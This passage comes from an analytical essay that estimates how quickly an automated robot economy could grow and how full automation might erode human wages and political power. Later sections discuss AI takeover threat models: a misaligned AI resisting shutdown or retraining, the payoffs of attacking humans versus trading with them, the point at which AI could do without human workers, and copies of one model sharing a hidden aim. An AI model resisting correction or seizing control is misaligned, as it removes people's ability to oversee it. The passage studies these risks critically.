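Take *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.7, which are illustrative numbers and not Binder's data. An industry with a yearly output of $100 uses up $50 and invests the other $50. Each extra dollar of yearly output requires 70 cents of capital, so the investment adds about $71 of yearly output. The growth rate is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71 a year. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is

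ln 2 / *g* = 0.693 / 0.714 ≈ 0.97 years

or a little under 12 months. If people consumed half of the surplus, *g* would fall by half and doubling would take about 23 months.

Construction time slows growth further. If new capital takes *L* years to become usable, the factories that open today were paid for out of the smaller output of *L* years ago, so

*g* = ((1 − *a*) / *k*) × *e*^(−*gL*)

With the same illustrative numbers, a six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to about 15 months, and a two-year delay would lengthen it to about two years.

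Binder's full calculation solves this problem for all industries at once. He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested half of its output, it would double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 sectors, provides more detail. This table converts its growth rates into doubling times, with each row adding a cost or delay to the rows above it:

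| What the estimate includes | Today's operating hours | Wartime hours | Non-stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Doubled capital needs for mining and fossil fuels | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
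| Consumption of part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

At wartime hours, factories run day and night but still stop for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between that and non-stop operation, the theoretical maximum. The last row cuts growth roughly in half and gives 26 months at wartime hours, so his 20-month figure appears to leave out some of the other costs and delays.

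The essay also plays down the cost of robots and chips. Binder writes that it could rise tenfold without significantly affecting growth, but in the technical series a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time at wartime hours from about 11 months to 18. That is a substantial slowdown, though output would still grow far faster than it does today.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction would make up 20 percent instead of about 5 percent. Robots would account for only 1.4 percent. This economy could grow without robot doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because building another steel mill doesn't require them.

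Robots could also use different production methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines an economy without the offices and driver's cabs that exist only for human workers, and with cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also considers a return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers but less machinery per ton than one in 2017, so the older mill could be the better choice if robots made labour cheap. Together, these changes might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is fairly confident about removing the offices but much less certain how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines.

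### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. He says it would pay for itself in six weeks, which is right given his assumptions. The robot would replace $720 of labour a day, so it would recover its price in about 42 days.

It is generous to assume that the robot works as fast as a person, never stops for repairs and costs nothing to run. If it worked only 2,000 hours a year, like a full-time employee, it would take six months to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked half the time would take about nine months. Its work would also lose value as more robots became available to do the same job.

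The price of humanoid robots depends on mass production. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts their current cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and do much of the engineering to order. But the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the number of robots couldn't double every six weeks, because somebody would also have to build the factories, mines and power stations that produce and supply the new ones.

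### The slow start

The one-year doubling time applies only to an economy that already makes enough of the machines it needs to expand quickly. Today's economy makes few of them and plenty of consumer goods. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition from today's economy to the fast-growing one, assuming that AI can already do all the work and that people keep consuming as much as they do now.

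Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because these industries start as a small part of the economy. Utilities, Binder's measure of energy production, grow more slowly because they are already a large industry and power stations require a lot of capital. With factories running at wartime hours, energy production takes 2.4 years to double even if new equipment is ready immediately. With a half-year construction delay and half of all income going into investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

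These figures make Forethought's first stage look optimistic. If energy production took four years to double, it would be hard to increase output tenfold within a few years, however well an AI directed the workers.

Taking apart existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months. Most of this stock consists of homes, shops and hospitals that people are using, and it contains little that a factory needs. Binder expects investors to bid against each other at first for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise and factories might even hire more people.

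Starting small delays growth less than one might expect. In a simpler model, Binder finds that total output would double in about 12 years even if investors put only 0.1 percent of GDP into a fully automated sector each year. The same compounding could make a small hidden base like the ones in Clymer's story very large, but with existing technology this would take much longer than the two years U3 takes.

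### How many robots companies could build by 2030

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examine the start-up phase from the other direction, by counting factories and components. Their study for the research institute Epoch AI assumes that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers do the job, and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. It gives these estimates of recent production:

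| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoids have the fastest growth, but from a tiny starting number, and customers buy most of them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière therefore trust the trend for four-legged robots more.

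Researchers have looked at wartime industries to estimate how production might respond to a sudden surge in demand. American fighter plane production multiplied by 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. But even with generous government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

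The first delay is the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Construction takes two years or more in most Western countries, although companies there could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much space as 20 factories the size of Tesla's enormous plant in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and between 40,000 and 120,000 could run them.

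Manufacturers already make enough cameras, batteries and bearings for many more robots. The scarcest parts are *precision reducers*, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so this is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs.

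Reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, so suppliers could expand. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold under a large surge in demand. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they estimate these yearly production rates by the end of 2030:

| Type of robot | Clearly or probably achievable | Plausible with a stronger expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
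| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would take unusually good luck. Extrapolating from historical growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million, but the shortage of factories and reducers lowers the estimate considerably.

### A million robots a month

The economic zones in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a rate of 12 million a year. If these were all humanoids, that would exceed the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. In their timetable, companies would still spend much of 2028 building factories.

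The robots in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* include autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. The world already made 49 million drones and wheeled robots in 2025, so a million robots a month isn't remarkable in itself. Whether those robots can build factories matters much more.

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the story's estimate on the American car industry, which makes about a million cars a month. They reason that converting a tenth of its factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that ratio, making a million robots a month would take the equivalent of the whole industry, unless the robots were much easier to make than cars.

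They acknowledge that this would be faster than any past conversion of assembly lines, but they think superintelligent managers could achieve it by tracking every delivery and guiding the workers. As a precedent, they cite Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. That is good evidence that determined management can speed up construction, but weaker evidence that it can speed up the supply of parts. A data centre mostly uses equipment that suppliers already make, while the zones would need many more reducers than anyone produces.

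A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a forum post, guesses that a wartime effort run by humans might increase humanoid production about tenfold a year. In Denain and Rivière's example, production is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. Tenfold growth would raise it to 2 million a year by the end of 2028, a sixth of the rate in *AI 2027*. A superintelligence might close some of the gap by designing robots that need fewer scarce parts. Many could use wheels instead of legs, and Denain and Rivière note that better software already lets robots with simple grippers do precise work.

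The later growth in *AI 2027* is harder to reconcile with existing technology. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, whereas in Binder's model energy production wouldn't even have doubled after two years. *AI 2027* depends on superintelligence inventing much better machines, which make economic growth about 30 times faster within a few years. At that rate, an economy that now doubles every 20 years would double in about eight months.

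With only existing technology, Consensus-1 would need several more years before it could safely do without human workers, but it could use that time to gain influence.

### Raw materials

A larger economy would use up the best ores and have to mine poorer ones. Binder argues that even large increases in mining costs would have little effect, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth falls only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc requires 20 times as much capital.

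Declining ore quality matters most for copper. According to the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, miners extracted ore that was about 2 percent copper in 1900, and today's ore is about 0.5 percent. In an economy ten times as large, they would have to mine ore that is about 0.15 percent copper. At around 0.1 percent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium, which is plentiful, instead of copper for most electrical purposes. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but half as heavy.

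Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Coal and natural gas would last longer, but burning them at that scale would severely damage the climate. Long-term growth would therefore require switching to electricity from other sources.

### Energy

Switching to clean electricity would slow growth because solar and nuclear power require more capital. In Binder's series, the doubling time at wartime hours rises from about 11 months with fossil fuels to about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 months with solar panels and batteries. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage. A reader objected that this wouldn't provide reliable power, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time with solar would probably be longer.

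In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that a solar power industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. In an economy that runs on solar power, that industry would limit growth more than any other.

Better technology could loosen this limit. Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to make them last for decades, but an economy that doubled every few months could use panels that lasted only one year. Binder calculates that a solar power system with such panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. When he includes the factories and construction delays, he finds that energy production could double in about 16 days. The design depends on new kinds of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder warns that robots, vehicles and chips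 need longer supply chains than energy does, so the whole economy might not grow as fast.

### Chips

Robots need computing power to control them, and the most advanced chips are among the hardest products to make. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might become the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. But he hadn't studied the problem in detail, and conceded that a chip bottleneck might not show up in his tables because they combine chips with other products. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce.

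The speed of growth also depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. On his central estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power, replacing one worker would take about eight servers and cost over $3 million. Binder accepts that such costs would seriously slow growth, though he expects them to fall quickly.

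Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those workers know, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by experiment.

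Cotra's reply is more convincing if the workers are still there to teach the AI. An AI that killed or lost them too early would have to rediscover their knowledge by trial and error, in the same factories it needed to keep itself running.

### Tasks that resist automation

Robots might learn to do nearly everything and still need people for a few jobs. Binder argues that workers whose jobs disappeared could take over the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still required a human, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects that AI would probably have learned to do those tasks too by then.

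This works only if people can move to the places that need them. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or repair cables in crawl spaces. Lee thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions of human workers, not the few thousand Cotra suggests. As long as it needed them, the AI couldn't kill everyone without losing workers it depended on.

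Lee also doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, or last long enough between repairs. Repair costs could delay Binder's six-week payback or prevent it. At $30 an hour, a week of non-stop work is worth about $5,000, so a robot that needed a $5,000 repair every week would never pay for itself. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's humanoids more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing robots far more useful.

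Cotra and Lee both forecast the arrival of *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems that could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years.

Most of this disagreement is about when robots will be able to replace people, whereas Binder calculates what would happen afterwards. Lee expects companies to need 10 to 20 years after the first working prototype to produce between 100 million and a billion good robots. Binder's model reaches hundreds of millions about eight years after full automation becomes possible. Someone could agree with Lee that such robots are decades away and still accept that industry would grow very quickly once they arrived.

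### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid robot factories or approve them slowly. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but doubts that it could prevent an industrial explosion everywhere. If one American state banned the factories, companies could build them in another. Countries would face the competitive pressure that Scott Alexander describes. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much.

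Even supporters of a slowdown expect rapid growth. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a new scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the economy roughly doubles every year, although the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

People might also not want that many more goods. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or only three to four doublings. After that, growth would need another purpose, such as an arms race. A misaligned AI that wanted more factories for its own ends would not need customers.

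A comment posted with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, argues that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. Binder argues that competition makes it likely, because he expects at least one country to allow the robots and become far richer as a result.

That country would still need outside supplies of chips, machine tools and precision parts until its robots could make them. In *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. A few governments acting together could therefore hold back a newcomer during the slow start, but not once its factories could supply themselves.

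## What happens to human work, income and political power

Companies would need a great many human workers to build a robot economy, which might need none once it was built. People who lost their wages would have to live on other income, such as dividends or public payments, and would need some way to make sure it continued.

### Work during the build-out

Manual workers might do well at first. In the investment boom that Binder expects, companies would compete for construction workers and idle factories would start hiring, possibly for several years.

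Office workers would face competition sooner than manual workers, since software can spread without new factories. Accountants could lose their jobs while electricians get raises. AI already does transcription, routine translation and small programming jobs for far less than people charge. Binder thinks that even if the first AGI cost as much as a human employee, it would cost a fraction of that within a year.

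Wages in general could also rise for a while as machines took over more tasks. If building a house involves 20 tasks and machines learn to do 19 of them very cheaply, customers can afford many more houses. Each house still needs a person for the last task, so the people who do it can charge a lot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) includes a simplified model of this pattern, in which wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. By then, so many displaced workers are competing for the few remaining tasks that labour is no longer scarce.

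For this reason, employment figures from late 2026 are weak evidence about full automation. The surveys of businesses and employees measure how much people use AI, not how many jobs it has replaced. Binder wrote in August that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but that he had failed to automate his own job. High employment would be normal if AI never replaced most workers, or if wages were still on the rising part of the curve.

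### What a robot costs per hour

A $30,000 robot that works 8,000 hours a year for three years costs $1.25 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it does a job as well and as fast as a person, an employer who can get one has no financial reason to pay a person more than the robot costs.

Let *P* be the robot's price, *H* the hours it works before it wears out, *c* the cost of power and repairs per hour, and *q* its speed compared with a human's. The most that a person can earn per hour for the same task is then

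*w* = (*P* / *H* + *c*) / *q*

If power and repairs cost another $1.25 an hour, the wage ceiling is $2.50 an hour. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn $5,000. If the robot were half as fast as a person, the ceiling would be $5 an hour. A minimum wage wouldn't raise the ceiling, because employers would buy the robot instead.

The ceiling on wages could be much higher if robots broke down often. With the $5,000 weekly repair bill from Timothy B. Lee's objection, it would be over $30 an hour. It would also stay high while companies wanted far more robots than factories could make. A $30,000 robot might then rent for $20 an hour, and a person could charge nearly as much. Wages would fall as production caught up and rents dropped towards the cost of making and running a robot.

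Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) notes that people have feared mass unemployment from machines before, yet two centuries of automation brought higher average wages. Most economists conclude that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But earlier machines did a narrow range of tasks, so workers could move to other tasks. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. If robots and AI could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, the ceiling on wages would apply to the new jobs as well.

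It wouldn't apply where customers want a human, as with Binder's examples of babysitters and singers. As other goods became cheaper, people might spend a larger share of their money on such services, much as farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy when they became more efficient. But these jobs would have to employ nearly everyone who had lost other work, and many of the customers would have lost their wages too.

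### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Some economists think people could still earn good money even if AI were better at everything. The economist Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), relying on *comparative advantage*, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain the principle with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. Alice can prepare her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the same reasoning to human-level AI, which would also have to choose between uses of its limited capacity.

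Suppose an AI can use an hour on a chip either to do research worth $100 or to service ten server racks. Servicing a rack therefore means giving up $10 of research. A person who services one rack an hour can earn up to $10, despite being ten times slower. If the AI's research became ten times more valuable, the person could earn up to $100. This is why Salib and Goldstein think that trade with humans could become more attractive as AI improves.

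However, unlike Alice's hours, the supply of chips can grow. Companies would keep making more chips as long as an extra hour on one earned more than it cost. If that hour cost $1, they would expand until the research it produced was also worth only about $1. Servicing a rack would then cost the AI ten cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that to do it.

If supervising people and correcting their mistakes costs nothing, comparative advantage guarantees that a person is worth hiring at some wage above zero, but not that anyone can live on that wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. A reply in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if robots cost a twentieth as much as people, any company that kept its human workers would go out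 of business. The $1.25 robot costs even less, about one twenty-fourth as much as a worker on $30 an hour.

The same growth that lowered wages could make necessities more expensive. Suppose a field grows enough food for one person, and the food normally sells for $1,000 a year. If an AI company would pay $5,000 a year to put solar panels there, the farmer would grow food only if it earned at least as much. Someone working full time at $2.50 an hour would then need all their wages for food, leaving nothing for housing or heating. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which virtual entertainment and pleasure-inducing drugs are abundant, but competition for land and energy makes necessities unaffordable for people.

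Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument depends on which resource AI is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by trading food or electricity for their work. An AI that was short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a more powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. But in Binder's model, energy production grows more slowly than most other industries at first, so energy could well be scarce in the early years.

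### Living on dividends and public payments

People without wages could live on income from shares, or on government payments funded by taxing the machines' owners. *AI 2027* includes a luxurious basic income of this kind. If output grew tenfold, people could receive only a tenth of it and still get as much as the whole economy produces today. Binder thinks everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation.

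It is harder to explain what would make the owners or the government keep paying. A share in a company is valuable because managers, courts and ultimately the police respect the owner's claim. If an AI ran the company and decided to build more factories instead of paying dividends, the shareholders could go to court. But if AI also ran the police and the army, a judgment in the shareholders' favour would matter only if those systems obeyed it. Shareholders would need either AI systems that reliably followed the law or people who could still force those systems to follow it.

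Owners could also lose influence without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If someone's wealth grew by 5 percent a year while the economy doubled every year, after ten years they would be about 60 percent richer, but their share of the economy would have fallen to less than a five-hundredth of what it was.

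Most people depend much more on wages than on investments. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. If those wages disappeared and the government replaced them, people would rely on its goodwill for nearly everything they bought, and it could threaten to cut off their payments. The government would also no longer depend on its citizens' earnings for part of its revenue, as it does today.

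*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), by an Oxford economist, explores a worst case in which the rich and powerful see no reason to pay for other people's welfare. After the Industrial Revolution, governments created pensions, unemployment insurance and public education partly because they feared socialist revolutions. Elites also needed workers and soldiers. If robots could do the work and the fighting, Carvalho argues, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and might start to dismantle public education. This scenario assumes that elites would act mainly from self-interest. Some would probably be generous, particularly if everyone could live well on a small part of total output, but nobody could force the others to share.

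### Why governments might stop listening

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. A country that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even authoritarian governments had to educate their people, and Kulveit and colleagues say this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

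Full automation would weaken each of the ways a state depends on its citizens. AI companies could supply most of the tax revenue. Robots could replace soldiers and police officers, who can now refuse orders or side with a rebellion. AI could also draft and interpret laws, perhaps making them too complicated for citizens to understand without its help. Barak has warned of a tax office staffed by AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if the government ordered them to target its opponents.

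Oil states suggest what might follow, because their rulers can raise money without taxing citizens much. Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on jobs, subsidies and services for citizens. Those citizens still have little say in how their countries are run. A rich state may therefore look after people it doesn't need without giving them power.

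Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if people establish them before the wealth arrives. *Position* recommends passing taxes on AI early, before governments lose their incentive to do so. Early laws would still need protection, because a later government could repeal them.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

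Kulveit and colleagues combine these economic and political changes into one argument. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to serve people to some extent. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

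If AI replaces human work and thought, people have less influence through either. AI may also act on existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. For example, a company that profits from addictive products could use AI to make them more addictive.

AI could push humans out of the economy even if nobody plans it and the AI systems aren't misaligned. A company that waits for human approval loses customers to a faster rival. A government that keeps human administrators worries about falling behind another country. Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes AI more necessary. Each decision may be reasonable even if most people dislike the combined result.

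Culture would change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

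Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence government and the economy have on each other can spread harm as well as correct it. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly use their profits to resist rules that protect human jobs, and then earn even more.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*. People might be richer than today while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy. Their paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce a wealth of art and media but have little influence within modern states. In the more severe outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

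As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, restricting what AI may own, and using AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more money it costs them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

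The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It leaves out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which could slow things down. Jedlička adds that people can still decide not to do what a technology makes possible. Expectations can also change events before the technology arrives, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI.

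The American votes against data centres support Jedlička's argument, since people resisted before most of them had lost any work. But companies could build elsewhere, which is the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed. He doesn't show that people would win, and he expects that some conflicts could make things worse.

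Another objection is that humanity never controlled its economy or culture. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it did. They point out that even very cruel systems relied on people, so their subjects kept some influence, and systems that neglected basic needs eventually collapsed. A fully automated system could neglect those needs and keep running.

Kulveit and colleagues think obedient AI would not be enough to solve the problem, even though its owners could ask it how to remain in charge. AI advisers might honestly tell each of two rival governments to automate its army before the other did, leaving both with armies that no longer needed citizens. But good advisers might also help the governments agree on a treaty. Nobody knows yet whether more capable advisers would make such agreements easier or harder.

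### Whether democracies would allow mass poverty

Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a democracy wouldn't tolerate a permanent underclass, and that voters would force the government to respond if AI caused widespread economic pain. He observes that few people in either major American party would leave everything to the market, and that fear or dislike of AI is common among supporters of both. Growth from automation could pay for a larger safety net while reducing the national deficit.

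Barak is less confident that democracies will survive. Existing laws weren't written with AI surveillance or mass automated decisions in mind. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to restrain. A few people might also have far better models than everyone else. Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems of their own.

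His argument is compatible with much of what Kulveit and colleagues say, because votes can protect incomes as long as elections decide who governs. During the first large wave of job losses, voters would probably still have human police officers, soldiers and taxpayers on their side. If voters waited until those groups had gone, a government could ignore an election result at much less risk. Slow job losses could therefore be more dangerous than a sudden shock if they delayed the political response.

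### When people could no longer take control back

People can rely on AI without losing control for good, since they often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace the decision-maker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Becoming dependent on AI, losing skills and losing the ability to use force could each bring people closer to that point, and they could happen at different times.

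**Dependence on AI-run supply.** If AI ran farms, power grids and transport, switching it off could cause hunger and blackouts. At some point, people might no longer be able to survive a shutdown long enough to restore essential services by other means. Stockpiles, manual controls and separate backup systems would delay that point. Even a deeply dependent country might be able to replace its AI systems one at a time, just as a city can replace a water company without turning off the water.

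**Loss of skills.** A country also needs people who know how to run things without AI. Carvalho fears that competition from AI would discourage people from learning difficult skills and leave them fewer successful experts to learn from. This could begin before AI could do the jobs, because students would avoid careers they expected to disappear. If a country stopped training grid engineers and their careers lasted 40 years, about half would have retired after 20 years. People could relearn the skills while some experts and working equipment remained, but the country would have to get by until they had done so.

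**Loss of control over force.** The most serious threshold would be the point at which nobody could make the AI systems, or whoever commanded them, obey. Surveillance could stop protests before they grew, and automated troops would not refuse to fire on a crowd. This might happen while most people still had jobs, since an army can automate faster than the rest of a country. A population that kept control of force could decide to endure shortages and retrain its engineers, but one that lost it would need permission to start.

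Annual employment statistics would miss much of this. Governments could instead test whether essential services can run without AI, count the people qualified to operate them, and check who can lawfully and physically stop an automated weapon.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems a reason not to use force. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may switch it off or retrain it. A misaligned AI with long-term goals would expect this and try to prevent it. People would in turn expect resistance and try to disable it first. They illustrate the conflict with invented payoffs, giving the humans' result first:

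| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and the AI would both be better off at peace than at war, but each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because the loser of a surprise attack couldn't enforce it. Nor would a legal right not to be switched off, because people would gain nothing by honouring it and the AI couldn't trust them to do so.

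Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as corporations do. For example, an AI could sell a vaccine formula in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 units of value from every deal, then 1,667 deals bring it more than the 5,000 it could gain from a successful attack. They oppose giving AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, because these rights could suddenly change the balance of power.

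There is evidence that trade can reduce conflict among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to trade between humans and AIs, because the human groups had similar abilities and neither could replace the other with machines.

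The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the fact that a gain now is usually worth more than the same gain later, and write that including it would generally just require more deals. In fact it can put a limit on what trade is worth. If a payoff one deal later is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now, an endless series of deals is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

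This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. With one deal a day, a payoff a year away would have to be worth at least about 80 percent of the same payoff today. In an economy where capital doubled every year, it would be worth only about half, and the whole series of deals would be worth about 1,600. An attack would then be worth more than the deals unless their value grew nearly as fast as the economy. It might grow that fast because of comparative advantage, but the falling cost of robots and chips suggests that the value of human work would not keep up.

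Even when cooperation has good payoffs, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AIs legal rights would signal peaceful intentions and build trust through repeated deals. They concede that this would fail with an AI that was powerful enough to win with almost no losses, or one that had no use for human work.

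Salib and Goldstein's proposal conflicts with the advice of Kulveit and colleagues to restrict what AI may own. An AI with property rights would have less reason to start a war, but it could peacefully buy the land and energy that people need. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights on the condition that AI systems not use their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the same worry by arguing that people could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. People would have to take these steps while their governments still needed them.

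## Whether one AI would act alone or many would compete

In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of the AI model Agent-4 follow one plan, its developer OpenBrain stays ahead of its competitors, and the American and Chinese AI systems make a secret deal at humanity's expense. These are three separate assumptions, and critics often challenge them by arguing that real AI systems would be much less united.

A united takeover requires an AI's copies to act as a team. It also requires a lead long enough for the AI to ignore its rivals, or an alliance among evenly matched AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of teamwork among copies is 70 percent, the chance of a long lead is 40 percent and the chance of an alliance is 50 percent, all independent. A united takeover would then be possible in 49 percent of cases. If a critic proved that no laboratory could get far ahead, the figure would fall only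 to 35 percent.

### Whether copies of one model would act as a team

The company that trains a leading model can run many copies of it, and most other organisations will find renting copies cheaper than training their own model. All the copies have the same weights, so if training gave the model a hidden aim, they would presumably all share it.

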